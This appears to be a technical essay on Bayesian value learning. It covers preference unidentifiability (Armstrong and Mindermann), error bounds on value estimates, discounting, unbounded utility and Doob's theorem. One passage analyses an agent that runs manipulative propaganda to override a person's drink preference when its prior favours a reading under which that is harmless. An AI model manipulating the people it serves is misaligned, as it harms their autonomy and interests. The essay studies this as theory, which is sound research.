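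An agent can pass the check and still be wrong about what a person wants. Suppose an agent is sure that people who pick tea on 80% of mornings secretly want coffee, and that people who pick it on 60% of mornings want tea. It starts at even odds between the two readings and expects to use its whole budget of 0.25. After the hundred mornings, it gives reading B, in which the person wants coffee, a probability of 0.9999. If the person prefers tea, the agent is almost certain of a falsehood, and more mornings will only make it more certain. Its forecasts are excellent, and its prior had a grain of truth about the rate, but not about the pair, because it gave the true pair (rate 0.8, tea preferred) a probability of zero.

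michaelcohen distinguishes a learner's uncertainty about its goal from the prospect of reducing that uncertainty, and argues that the hope that an uncertain learner will be careful confuses the two. He measures the prospect by the expected information gain, which is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's beliefs after m more steps from its beliefs today. An agent that expects no further change in its beliefs about goals acts on the average of the candidate utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. X behaves exactly like an agent that is certain its goal gives tea 0.9 and coffee 0.1.

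Suppose the agent can sign a contract that supplies only tea, or only coffee, forever. Buying drinks day by day reduces utility by 0.01 per step. An agent that expected to learn the person's preference soon would buy daily for a while, because waiting and then choosing correctly yields about 0.99. X expects to learn nothing, so it expects 0.9 from the tea contract and 0.89 from buying tea daily. It therefore signs the tea contract immediately, and Y signs the coffee contract. michaelcohen adds that the expected information gain goes to 0 under the agent's own policy, so a learner should understand the true goal well by the time it stops learning.

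### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a richer record of behaviour would not remove the ambiguity between the two readings of the tea example. They study inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose optimally, with at most some random noise. But people have systematic biases, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner can infer without knowing in advance what those biases are.

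They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state of the world. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning somebody with that planner and reward function would behave exactly as the person does. In the example, reading A combines a reward for tea with a planner that occasionally makes mistakes, and reading B combines a reward for coffee with a planner that usually gets things wrong.

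To separate this problem from ordinary learning, they assume the observer knows the environment and the person's policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in states that never come up. The observer can already predict every action, so further watching cannot help. Their first theorem is that every reward function is still possible. For any reward function R, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour. This holds for every policy and every reward function, so behaviour alone places no restriction on what the person wants.

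The observer also cannot find a policy that is safe under all these rewards. The *regret* of a policy under R is how far its return falls short of the best attainable return. When a policy's regrets under R and −R are added, its own return cancels out, leaving the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy could get under R. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half of that gap or more. Taking the reward function with the largest gap shows that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the greatest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Always serving tea has regret 0 if the person prefers tea and 1 if the person prefers coffee. Tossing a coin every afternoon has regret 0.5 either way, and no policy has a better worst case.

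Two more familiar kinds of ambiguity are less troublesome. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change which policies are best. A person's choices may also fit several reward functions because the person has faced too few situations, which researchers can address by observing the person in more. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) give conditions under which this works if the way the person chooses is known. If it is unknown, observing the person in many more situations may not help.

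### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a prior preferring simple explanations to complicated ones favours the planner that ignores its reward. This is surprising because that planner looks contrived, and a theorem that allows every explanation usually loses its force under such a prior.

They measure complexity by K, the length of the shortest program, as AIXI's prior does. Then they construct three *degenerate* pairs that are compatible with any policy π:

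| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for the tea drinker |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere | The person wants nothing and just acts this way. |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | The person wanted tea on exactly the 80 mornings with tea and coffee on the other 20. |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | The person has always picked the drink they wanted least. |

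(Their policies are deterministic, but a policy may use a pseudo-random rule to decide which mornings bring coffee.)

Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. A few lines of code can also build each of the degenerate pairs from π. In any reasonable programming language, each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair. If c is ten and the prior gives each pair a weight proportional to 2^(−K), no compatible pair can start out more than 1,024 times as probable as a degenerate one. Observing more behaviour can't change these odds, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour.

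The same reasoning applies to opposites. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel, and it takes only a few more bits to describe. A learner that favors simpler explanations therefore can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair we would consider reasonable is a good deal more complex than the degenerate ones. They state this as a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of "reasonable", which would largely solve the problem. Their evidence is the amount of detail a reasonable pair has to specify. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate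 than for wine. A planner that treats this as a bias has to specify how strong it is, for which goods and in which people. The policy only records what people pay, not which part of the price is a mistake. People's judgements about such things also vary. Studies have found systematic differences between Americans and Indians in how they explain the same behaviour, and people disagree about the rational answer to standard puzzles about gambling, sometimes changing their minds after hearing an argument. If settling all these choices takes even 100 bits beyond the policy, the prior odds against the reasonable pair, compared with a degenerate one, are about 10³⁰ to 1.

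Complexity depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest code. But the designer would already have to know which pair is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider complexity measures that penalise long running times. These seem to count against the greedy planner, which has to compute the policy once for every action it compares. But if the planner can read the reward function's source code, it can find the policy there and run it only once, which removes the disadvantage. The planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy anyway. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but one can construct others that meet this requirement, for instance by using one degenerate pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

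The same problem arises in physics, but physicists can tolerate it. We can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and a "law" that prints out the whole history would be a degenerate split of the same sort. Simplicity has still served physicists well, and when it leaves two splits tied, both agree about everything anyone will ever measure. A value learner can't ignore such a tie, because it has to act on the values in its split.

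The conjecture is easier to doubt than the theorems. If people have something like a reward function in their heads, the shortest program for their behaviour may well compute it, and the reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Even then, simplicity would not favour the reasonable pair over the degenerate ones, or the reasonable reward over its negative. This is a problem for proposals such as *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a forum post that suggests predicting what a human operator would do and then using a simplicity prior to help infer the operator's utility function. If nothing constrains the planner, the simplest utility function is zero everywhere. The prior can help only after somebody has specified how the operator's choices depend on what the operator wants.

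People work out what others want from their behavior all the time, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational, and that they did not get these assumptions from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few minimal ones would let a learner infer the rest from data.

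### Inferring goals in general environments

*Agents and Devices* (2018) uses such an assumption to apply inverse reinforcement learning to the same general environments as AIXI. Its method fixes a rule that turns a utility function and an exploration parameter ε into behaviour, calculates how probable the observed actions are under each utility function, and averages over all goals.

Suppose the person picks the preferred drink, except that with probability ε they pick at random. Then at most half of all picks can be mistakes. A tea drinker with ε = 0.4 picks tea on 80% of mornings, while a coffee drinker picks it on at most 50%. After 80 teas in 100 mornings, the odds favor this tea drinker over a coffee drinker with any value of ε by at least 235 million to 1. The same mornings did not change the odds between X and Y. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that people pick the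 drink they prefer at least half of the time, which observing their picks could not have established.

Applied to an agent in the real world, the method has a further difficulty. Most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning start with a finite list of states, a list of possible actions and a record of which actions the person took. An agent that receives raw percepts, such as a video feed, must work out for itself which events in the world are somebody's actions and what else the person could have done. Suppose it sees only the cup in the person's hand. A coffee drinker who never makes a mistake, but whose housemate finishes the coffee on 80% of mornings, produces the same cups as a tea drinker who slips on 20% of them. So the goal can remain ambiguous even if the agent assumes, correctly, that the person is perfectly rational. (If the agent could also see the coffee jar, it could tell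 the two apart.)

Better prediction would not help, because the argument already grants the agent a class of hypotheses that contains the truth and unlimited computing power to update on them. The argument also gives a reason to worry about less ideal agents. An agent needs a fairly accurate model of the world to achieve much in it, so a competent agent's model will be close to the ideal Bayesian agent's. It should therefore face the same ambiguity about goals, unless something about the approximation happens to prevent it. This assumes that we can divide an agent into a model of the world, a goal and a planner, which may be the wrong way to describe the systems that people build. Another worry is that observation does not reveal mistakes about goals. Seeing what a person drinks the next morning can show the agent that it predicted the wrong drink, but not that it was wrong about which drink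 the person wanted.

### Is it enough to be certain about the policy?

One reply is that a learner may never become certain of the utility function, but doesn't need to if it is certain about the policy. How well this reply works depends on whether "the policy" means what the person does or what the agent should do.

X and Y both know the person's policy almost perfectly. If they only had to copy it, both would serve tea on 80% of afternoons, and their disagreement about the goal wouldn't matter. The table gives the true value of four ways of choosing the afternoon drink.

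| Afternoon drink | If the person prefers tea | If the person prefers coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Always tea | 1 | 0 |
| Always coffee | 0 | 1 |
| Copy the person | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that copies the person does exactly as well as the person, whichever reading is true. That may be a good reason to build imitators, but an imitator also reproduces the person's mistakes, and it isn't a value learner. A value learner maximises expected utility, so X serves tea every afternoon. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers usually prefer learning a reward function to imitation when the agent has to outperform people or cope with new environments, where knowing what the person does is not enough.

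If "the policy" means the best policy for the agent, the reply is correct, because an agent that is certain which of its own policies is best doesn't need to know why. In the discussion under his post, michaelcohen suggests that a learner may need something like this certainty by the time it stops learning. Shah replies that even this is too much to require, since a household robot that never finds the optimal cleaning schedule is basically fine as long as it cleans somewhat regularly. On his view, it would be enough for the agent to find a policy that is good on every reading it still takes seriously. Whether the reply works then depends on which options the agent has. Suppose the agent could bring a tray with a small cup of each drink, with utility 0.9 on either reading. Y would bring the tray, X would be indifferent between the tray and tea, and neither would have to settle what the person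 prefers. Without the tray, no policy has a value above 0.5 on both readings, and neither X nor Y is certain which policy is best.

A policy that is good under every explanation of a person's preferences may stop being good when the options change. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee, either because they like the taste of tea or because they want caffeine and coffee makes them feel unwell. In a kitchen that stocks only ordinary tea and coffee, serving tea is best in both cases, so the agent can be certain of the best policy without knowing which explanation is true. Then the agent accompanies the person to a place that has only decaffeinated tea and cola. It should bring tea if the person wants the taste and cola if they want the caffeine. The agent could learn which by watching the person choose there, but it may have to bring the first drink before it has seen any such choice.

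The agent may also have options that the person never had, such as the permanent contract. The person has only ever chosen one drink at a time, so the agent has no choice of contract to copy. X and Y sign opposite contracts even though they agree to many decimal places about what the person will drink tomorrow.

The problem is worse if the agent can change the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann model an agent that can override a human's policy, for instance with manipulative propaganda. Suppose an advertising campaign would make the tea drinker pick cola every morning, and every agent correctly predicts this. On one hypothesis, the person would still want tea, and the campaign would have overridden their preference. On another, the person wants tea if there is no campaign and cola if there is one. This second goal is a fixed function of the history, so it meets the condition that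 the agent's actions can't alter which goal is right. Without the campaign, the person's picks are worth 0.8 on either hypothesis, because of the slips. With it, they are worth 0 on the first hypothesis and 1 on the second, so an agent runs the campaign if it gives the second hypothesis a probability above 0.8. An agent that starts at 0.9 runs it, and one that starts at 0.1 doesn't. Both predicted that the campaign would make the person pick cola, so seeing this happen gives neither a reason to change its probabilities.

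## When do accurate short-range predictions give accurate values?

Weak merging makes an agent's forecasts accurate over any stretch of fixed length, but a value adds up utility over an endless future. To see when such forecasts are enough, suppose the agent knows its goal u, so it can be wrong only about its environment. Suppose also that each step's utility is between 0 and 1 and the history h ends just before step t. The agent uses its mixture ξ to estimate the value of its policy π as Vₕ(π, ξ, u). The policy's true value is Vₕ(π, μ, u), where μ is the true environment.

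### A bound on the error

For a window of m steps, let dₘ be the finite-window prediction error after h, and let r = Γₜ₊ₘ/Γₜ be the share of the remaining discount weight that lies beyond the window. Then

|Vₕ(π, ξ, u) − Vₕ(π, μ, u)| ≤ dₘ + r.

For example, if the forecast of the next 50 steps is off by at most 0.03 and 1% of the weight falls on later steps, the estimated value is off by at most 0.04.

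We can prove the bound by splitting the discounted sum at the end of the window. The utility earned inside the window, divided by Γₜ, is a random number X between 0 and 1 − r. Its expectation is the integral, over b from 0 to 1 − r, of the probability that X exceeds b. Whether X exceeds b depends only on the next m steps, so its predicted and true probabilities differ by at most dₘ. The two expectations of X therefore differ by at most (1 − r) · dₘ. The utility earned after the window contributes between 0 and r under either distribution, so it adds at most r to the difference. The total difference is at most (1 − r) · dₘ + r, which is slightly better than the bound above. Leike proves the same kind of bound from two lemmas, one for the window and one for the rest.

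The bound (1 − r) · dₘ + r can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the next percept is a red or green light, and the agent gets utility 1 at every step of the window if it is green and 0 if it is red. The agent overestimates the probability of green by dₘ. It also expects utility 1 at every step after the window, when it will get 0. Its estimate is then too high by exactly (1 − r) · dₘ + r. Even if it had the right probability for green, its estimate would still be too high by r, because a forecast of the next m steps doesn't cover later ones.

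The bound also grows with the range of the utilities. If they run from −5 to 15 instead of from 0 to 1, the bound is 20 times as large.

### First the tolerance, then the window, then the time

Suppose we want the agent's value estimates to be off by less than 0.02. We choose a window long enough that, at every time, less than 0.01 of the remaining weight lies beyond it. Weak merging guarantees that, with probability 1, forecasts over a window of this length are always off by less than 0.01 from some time on. The estimated value is then off by less than 0.02. The same argument works for any other tolerance, so the error approaches 0.

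We can choose such a window for every tolerance only if the agent has a *bounded horizon*. This means that for every tolerance there is a fixed number of steps such that, at any time, the steps after those carry less than that fraction of the remaining discount weight. Leike calls the resulting theorem *on-policy value convergence*. If the agent has a bounded horizon and its forecasts merge weakly with the truth under its policy, then its estimate of that policy's value approaches the true value with probability 1.

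The window length has to be chosen before the waiting time, because weak merging provides a separate waiting time for each length and doesn't limit how quickly the waiting times grow with length. The forecasts might become good over 10 steps by step 1,000, but over 1,000 steps only by step ten million. If the window has to get longer as time passes, the agent may never forecast all of it well, because by the time it can forecast 1,000 steps well, it may need to forecast a billion.

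Geometric discounting avoids this. If γₜ = 0.99ᵗ, the share of weight beyond a window of m steps is 0.99ᵐ at every time step, so a window of 459 steps leaves just under 1% of the weight beyond it. The forecaster who believes that a fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + 1/(2√(t+1)) at step t merges weakly but not strongly with the truth. Its prediction error over the next 459 flips is about 0.08 at step 10,000 and about 0.009 at step 1,000,000, by which point its estimate of any value is off by less than 0.02.

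Researchers often adopt geometric discounting for this kind of convenience. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for instance, states its main definitions for geometric discounting, leaves other schemes to an appendix, and uses values that count only the next H steps. Given the bound on the contribution of later steps, leaving them out changes the values little when H is large enough, and the same H works at every time.

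Other discount weights require the agent to look further and further ahead. The table shows roughly how many steps cover 99% of the remaining weight.

| Weight of step t | At step 100 | At step 10,000 | At step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99ᵗ | 459 | 459 | 459 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | 113 | 942 | 9,230 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 9,900 | 990,000 | 99,000,000 |

The weights in the last row come from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). Since 1/(t(t+1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t+1), the weights from step t onward sum to exactly 1/t. The share of this remaining weight beyond a window of m steps is t/(t+m), so the window must be 99t steps long to leave out only 1%. Half of the remaining weight always falls after the agent has doubled its present age.

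Lattimore and Hutter think agents should be allowed a growing horizon, and point out that people generally become less short-sighted as they grow older. A designer might also dislike a fixed horizon. Under geometric discounting at 0.99, an agent that has run for a million steps still gives almost no weight to what happens 1,000 steps later.

These weights also show why values have to be divided by the remaining weight. Suppose an agent expects utility 1 at every step and always gets 0. Without the division, its error at step 1,000,000 is one millionth even though it has learned nothing, because only that much weight remains. After the division, its error is still 1. Lattimore and Hutter note that the division does not change which policy is best.

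### A patient agent whose values stay wrong

For the weights 1/(t(t+1)), weak merging isn't enough to guarantee accurate values. The drifting-coin forecaster gives a counterexample when the goal assigns utility 1 at step k if heads lead tails by at least √k after the first k flips, and 0 otherwise. The agent can't influence the coin, so its policy makes no difference.

Suppose that heads and tails are equal after n flips. The forecaster's error on the next flip is tiny if n is large, but every error favors heads, so it predicts that heads will gain about 2(√k − √n) on tails between step n and step k. If n = 10,000, the predicted gain by step 40,000 is 200. The lead required for utility at that step is also 200, so the forecaster puts the chance of reaching it at about one half. The true expected lead is 0, with a standard deviation of about 173, so the true chance is only 0.12.

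If we start at n = 1,000,000 and look at k = 4,000,000, all the leads and standard deviations are ten times as large and the two probabilities are the same. Only the ratio of k to n matters, as long as n is large:

| Step k | Predicted probability of utility 1 | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 4n | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 16n | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 100n | 0.79 | 0.16 |

To get values, we average these probabilities using the discount weights. The share of the remaining weight beyond step k is about n/k, so the weights spread the ratio x = n/k evenly between 0 and 1. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As n grows, the two values approach

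predicted: ∫₀¹ Φ((1 − 2√x)/√(1 − x)) dx ≈ 0.303,

true: ∫₀¹ Φ(−1/√(1 − x)) dx ≈ 0.075.

The forecaster's estimate is therefore about 0.23 too high, no matter how late in the sequence it is made. With probability 1, a fair coin produces equal numbers of heads and tails infinitely often, so the error keeps recurring and the estimate never converges to the true value.

This mistake can make the agent give up more than half of the value it could have had. Suppose that at one of these moments it can permanently exchange the coin for a guaranteed utility of 0.2 per step. It refuses because it estimates that the coin is worth 0.303.

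This is consistent with the bound. To leave only 1% of the weight outside the window, the window has to cover 99n flips, and the prediction error over that window stays at about 0.72 however large n is. The forecaster's predictions improve over any fixed number of flips, but not over a window that grows in proportion to n.

This problem does not arise for the same forecaster and goal under geometric discounting at 0.99. If heads and tails are level after a million flips, heads need at least 1,000 more flips to reach the required lead. By then less than 0.005% of the weight remains, so both values are practically 0. When heads are already close to the required lead, the bound of 0.02 still applies.

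The accuracy of the values also depends on the goal. With the same slower weights but a goal that gives utility 1 for every flip that lands heads, the errors on separate flips no longer build up into a lead. The estimate at step t is then too high by only about 1/(3√t), or 0.003 at step 10,000. An agent with a growing horizon can therefore use the same forecasts to value one goal accurately and another badly.

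*Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) motivates weak merging with a decision problem in which errors don't build up. In each period the agent makes a decision before it sees the outcome, then receives a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends only on that decision and that outcome. If the agent always makes the decision that looks best under its forecast, it loses at most twice its one-step prediction error compared with someone who knows the truth. With improving forecasts, its average loss over the first N periods approaches 0 as N grows. Even a very patient agent needs only good forecasts of the next outcome in this problem, because its current decision doesn't affect later periods.

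The value error in the coin example comes and goes with the state of the count, but in other examples it never goes away. Suppose a machine will never break, but at each step t a forecaster gives probability 1/(t+1) to the machine breaking permanently at that step. The goal gives utility 1 for every step at which the machine works. The forecaster merges weakly with the truth, since at step t it gives a probability of only m/(t+m) to a breakdown within the next m steps, or about 0.01 for ten steps at step 1,000. But with the weights 1/(t(t+1)), its estimate of the value tends to 1/2, while the true value is always 1. At every step, it gives even odds that the machine will last about as long again as it already has. With geometric discounting at 0.99, the error is only about 100/t.

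### When forecasts of the whole future are accurate

If the agent's forecasts merge strongly with the truth, it doesn't need a bounded horizon. Cohen and Hutter define the total variation distance between two forecasts of the whole future as the limit of the m-step prediction error as m grows. The limit exists because the error can't fall when the window gets longer and never exceeds 1. If we let m grow in the bound while keeping t fixed, the share of weight beyond the window vanishes and only this distance remains:

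|Vₕ(π, ξ, u) − Vₕ(π, μ, u)| ≤ total variation distance over the whole future.

The right-hand side does not depend on the discount weights. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies that it approaches 0 for every agent with a grain of truth, so such an agent learns the value of its own policy under any summable weights, including 1/(t(t+1)). The agent's patience may still affect how quickly the error falls.

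Suppose the second forecaster is a little less pessimistic and gives probability 1/(t+1)² to a breakdown at step t, instead of 1/(t+1). At step t, it then gives probability t/(t+1) to the machine never breaking. This is 1/2 at the first step, so the forecaster has a grain of truth. The total variation distance between its forecast and the truth is 1/(t+1), so its estimates are off by at most that much for any discount weights. The original forecaster gives probability 0 at every step to the true future, in which the machine works forever.

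Leike derives the same result for some agents that don't average over all their hypotheses. One uses the *minimum description length* principle. After each percept, it plans with the hypothesis that has the smallest sum of its description length and the number of bits needed to encode the history under it. This agent may keep switching hypotheses forever, but its forecasts still merge strongly with the truth if the true environment is in its class, so its estimates of its own policy's value converge.

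For weaker predictors such as the speed prior, the horizon must again be bounded. Leike shows that if it is, the average error in the value over all steps so far approaches 0 in every computable environment whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. The value may still be badly wrong at particular steps.

Game theorists use the two kinds of merging in a similar way. Sorin (1999), in *Merging, Reputation, and Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, uses strong merging for games with undiscounted payoffs and weak merging for discounted ones, in which only the near future matters much. But he needs something stronger than weak merging for discounted games, because he measures payoffs from the first stage of the game, whereas the theorem about values measures them afresh from each history. Payoffs measured from the first stage depend on how many bad forecasts a player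 makes before the good ones start, and a limit theorem doesn't give that number.

Sorin therefore uses a result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. Given the size of the grain of truth, an error threshold and a probability below 1, there is a number M such that, with at least that probability, next-step forecasts are off by more than the threshold in at most M stages. The same M works for all environments. If a player discounts payoffs so that no stage has a weight above λ, those M stages have a combined weight of at most Mλ, which is 0.01 when M = 1,000 and λ = 0.00001.

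### Goals that are not sums over steps

So far the goal has assigned a utility to each step, but someone may care about a feature of the whole history, such as whether a promise is ever broken. Let U(h′) be the total utility of an infinite history h′, as in Dewey's rule. There are no discount weights to divide by, but we can divide by what is still at stake. Let R(h) be the difference between the highest and the lowest total utility that a history beginning with h can still have. (More exactly, these are the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound, since no history may reach them.)

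If R(h) is finite, the predicted and true expectations of U differ by at most R(h) times the total variation distance between the forecasts of the whole future. The proof is the same as before, except that the area under the curve is now taken over a range of length R(h). The error relative to R(h) therefore approaches 0 for every agent with a grain of truth and every bounded utility function for which these expectations are defined. For a discounted sum in which every step can still have any utility from 0 to 1, R(h) is Γₜ, so measuring the error relative to R(h) agrees with the earlier definition of value.

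Weak merging again requires a stronger condition. A sufficient one is that for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a number m, the same for all histories, such that after m more steps the range still at stake is always less than ε times its current size. This condition replaces a bounded horizon.

*Continuity* is a weaker condition. Wyeth and Hutter call a utility function continuous if, along every infinite history, the first n steps determine the total utility more and more closely as n grows. Every discounted sum of utilities between 0 and 1 is continuous, because the weight remaining after n steps approaches 0. The utility function in the coin example is therefore continuous, although its values do not converge under weak merging. Continuity guarantees that the amount at stake eventually becomes small, so errors not divided by R(h) vanish trivially here too, but the amount need not shrink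 by a fixed proportion within a fixed number of steps.

Without continuity, a forecaster whose predictions merge weakly with the truth can still get expected utility completely wrong. The score introduced earlier to separate the drifting coin from a fair one, divided by ln n, tends to 0 for fair flips and to 1 according to the forecaster. Suppose the total utility is 1 if this ratio tends to 0, and 0 otherwise. After every finite history, the true expected utility is 1 and the forecaster's estimate is 0. No finite number of flips affects the ratio's limit, so observing more flips never narrows the range of possible utilities. An agent whose forecasts merge strongly with the truth would still estimate the expected utility correctly in the long run.

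Wyeth and Hutter's proof that a best policy exists relies on continuity and also assumes that only finitely many actions and percepts are possible at each step. They give an example of a discontinuous function with no best policy. An agent can press a button at any time, and only the first press counts. Pressing at step t gives a total utility of 1 − 1/t, with no discounting, and never pressing gives 0. Pressing at step 1,000 gives 0.999 and pressing at step 1,001 gives slightly more, so every policy that presses can be improved by waiting longer. But an agent that always waits gets 0. The function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent never presses, because that history has utility 0 while histories that match it for a very long time can have utility close to 1.

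This happens even though the agent knows its environment and its goal and can calculate the value of every policy exactly. The only difficulty is choosing a policy. In practice, the agent could settle for one within 0.001 of the upper limit, and many such policies exist.

### Why utility has to be bounded

All these results fail if utility has no upper limit, because R(h) can then be infinite and even a tiny prediction error can change the expected utility by any amount. For example, if an agent assigns a probability of one in a million to an outcome that won't happen, and that outcome has a utility of one billion, the error adds 1,000 to its expected utility.

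*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility for an agent that meets two conditions. First, the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a lower bound that a program can calculate from the environment's description. Second, the agent's utility function is unbounded, and a program can find, for any number, a finite string of percepts that guarantees at least that much utility.

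The proof constructs environments in which utility grows faster than probability shrinks. It numbers all the programs that output a whole number when they halt, and defines B(j) as the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. (If some computable function stayed above B from some point on, one could write a program that outputs a number larger than the limit on its own output.) The proof then turns each program into an environment that repeats the percepts the agent has seen so far and then delivers percepts whose utility is at least the program's output, whatever the agent does.

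The environment built from one of the first j programs has a probability of at least 1/f(j), for some computable function f. For infinitely many j, B(j) is larger than f(j), so the corresponding environment contributes at least 1 to the expected utility. The sum therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1 and can't converge to a finite number. These environments ignore the agent's actions, so this applies to every policy, and the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies. If utility also has no lower limit, and this can be exploited in the same way, the expected utility is undefined.

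More evidence doesn't help, because every environment in the construction agrees with all the percepts so far, and so infinitely many always remain. An agent may give the true environment a probability of 0.999999 and predict the next percept almost perfectly, and still have no finite expected utility for any policy. Discounting could help only if it made total utility bounded.

de Blanc considered the most questionable assumption to be that utility depends only on percepts, which he compared to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of about the people themselves. Replacing percepts with states of the world would not obviously solve the problem, however, since an agent with a rich enough class of hypotheses could also consider worlds with ever larger utilities.

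If each step has only finitely many possible actions and percepts, every continuous utility function is bounded, so the problem cannot arise. Suppose a continuous utility function were unbounded. Since there are only finitely many possible first steps, it would be unbounded among the histories that share some particular first step. Within that group, it would be unbounded among the histories that also share some particular second step, and so on. Following these steps forever gives an infinite history with finite utility, but histories that agree with it for arbitrarily many steps have arbitrarily large utilities, which contradicts continuity. For example, the number of coin flips before the first head, counted as 0 if no head ever comes, is unbounded, and it is discontinuous at the history of endless tails.

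### What remains open

Wyeth has posed the open problem of extending AIXI's convergence results to general utility functions. If every environment always delivers a next percept, the argument with R(h) extends the result about an agent's estimates for its own policy. The problem remains open for AIXI's actual class of hypotheses, some of which may stop producing predictions, and for results about whether the agent's behaviour becomes optimal. Wyeth and Hutter warn that convergence guarantees are difficult to prove for agents meant to succeed across such a wide range of environments.

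When hypotheses may stop, it is unclear what the estimates should converge to. Wyeth and Hutter compare treating the missing probability as the chance that the agent's history ends with treating it as ignorance about how the history continues. For the latter, they use the *Choquet integral*, which here amounts to assuming the least favourable continuation. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, both treatments give the same values, because the worst continuation then brings no further reward.

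The two treatments give different results in the example of the safe and the risky action, where playing safe is worth 1. The smallest possible reward in this example is 1, so under the pessimistic treatment the agent still counts a reward of 1 for every step after the predictions stop. This raises the value of always taking the risk from 2/3 to 4/3, so the risky policy becomes the better one.

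## What must the evidence contain for the learned goal to be the right one?

The bound dₘ + r on the error in a value estimate assumes that the agent knows its goal. A value learner doesn't, so its estimates have a third source of error. The bound for that case is derived here, not taken from a published theorem, but the derivation needs only Bayes' rule and the argument for the first two terms.

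### A third term in the bound

Suppose the history h ends just before step t, and let hₖ be a possible continuation that ends with step k. If hₖ came about, the learner would have some goal posterior wₖ, and it would expect step k to have the utility

ū(hₖ) = Σ wₖ(u) · u(hₖ), summed over goals.

Since ū gives every history a number between 0 and 1, it is formally a goal. By Bayes' rule, the learner's estimate Vₕ(π) equals the value of π under the mixture ξ and the composite goal ū. Armstrong and colleagues use the same construction to show that an agent that learns its reward function acts like an agent that maximises a single composite reward function.

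Now let u₀ be the true goal and define the *goal gap* over the next m steps as

gₘ = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜ · |ū(hₜ) − u₀(hₜ)| + … + γₜ₊ₘ₋₁ · |ū(hₜ₊ₘ₋₁) − u₀(hₜ₊ₘ₋₁)| ],

where the expectation uses the learner's own forecasts. Then

|Vₕ(π) − Vₕ(π, μ, u₀)| ≤ dₘ + r + gₘ.

To prove this, we first replace ū by u₀ inside the window while keeping the learner's forecasts, which changes the estimate by at most gₘ. The remaining difference is at most dₘ + r, by the argument for an agent that knows its goal.

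Better prediction lowers dₘ and allows longer windows, which lowers r. It does not lower gₘ by itself, because gₘ compares two utilities of the *same* history, and the forecasts only determine how much each history counts. For agent Y, which expects a utility of 0.8 from serving coffee to a person who prefers tea, the goal gap is always 0.8 · (1 − r), even if Y forecasts every percept perfectly.

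The goal gap shrinks if the learner identifies its goal. After any history, ū differs from u₀ by at most the probability that the learner assigns to wrong goals after that history. The goal posterior is a martingale, so the learner's expected future value of this probability equals its current value, 1 − wₕ(u₀). Hence gₘ ≤ 1 − wₕ(u₀), however long the window is.

The gap is 0 if the evidence identifies the goal, but it is also 0 if the remaining goals agree about the histories that the learner's policy will produce. The bound may overstate the error, because ū can be too high in some futures and too low in others.

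### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that Bayesian learners identify an unknown parameter under very general conditions. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof for independent observations. Suppose the true parameter θ is a random draw from the prior, and each observation is an independent draw from a distribution P_θ. If no two parameters have the same distribution, then with probability 1 the posterior probability of any neighbourhood of θ, however small, approaches 1 as observations accumulate.

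The core of the proof is the martingale argument again. The posterior probability of a set of parameters converges to the probability that the learner would give it after seeing the whole infinite sequence. That sequence reveals θ, because the frequency of each kind of observation tends to its true probability, and only one parameter fits all those probabilities. A learner that had seen everything would therefore be certain of θ, and the posterior must approach that certainty. (Most of Miller's work goes into a technical point, that the rule for reading θ off the sequence is regular enough for conditional probabilities to make sense.)

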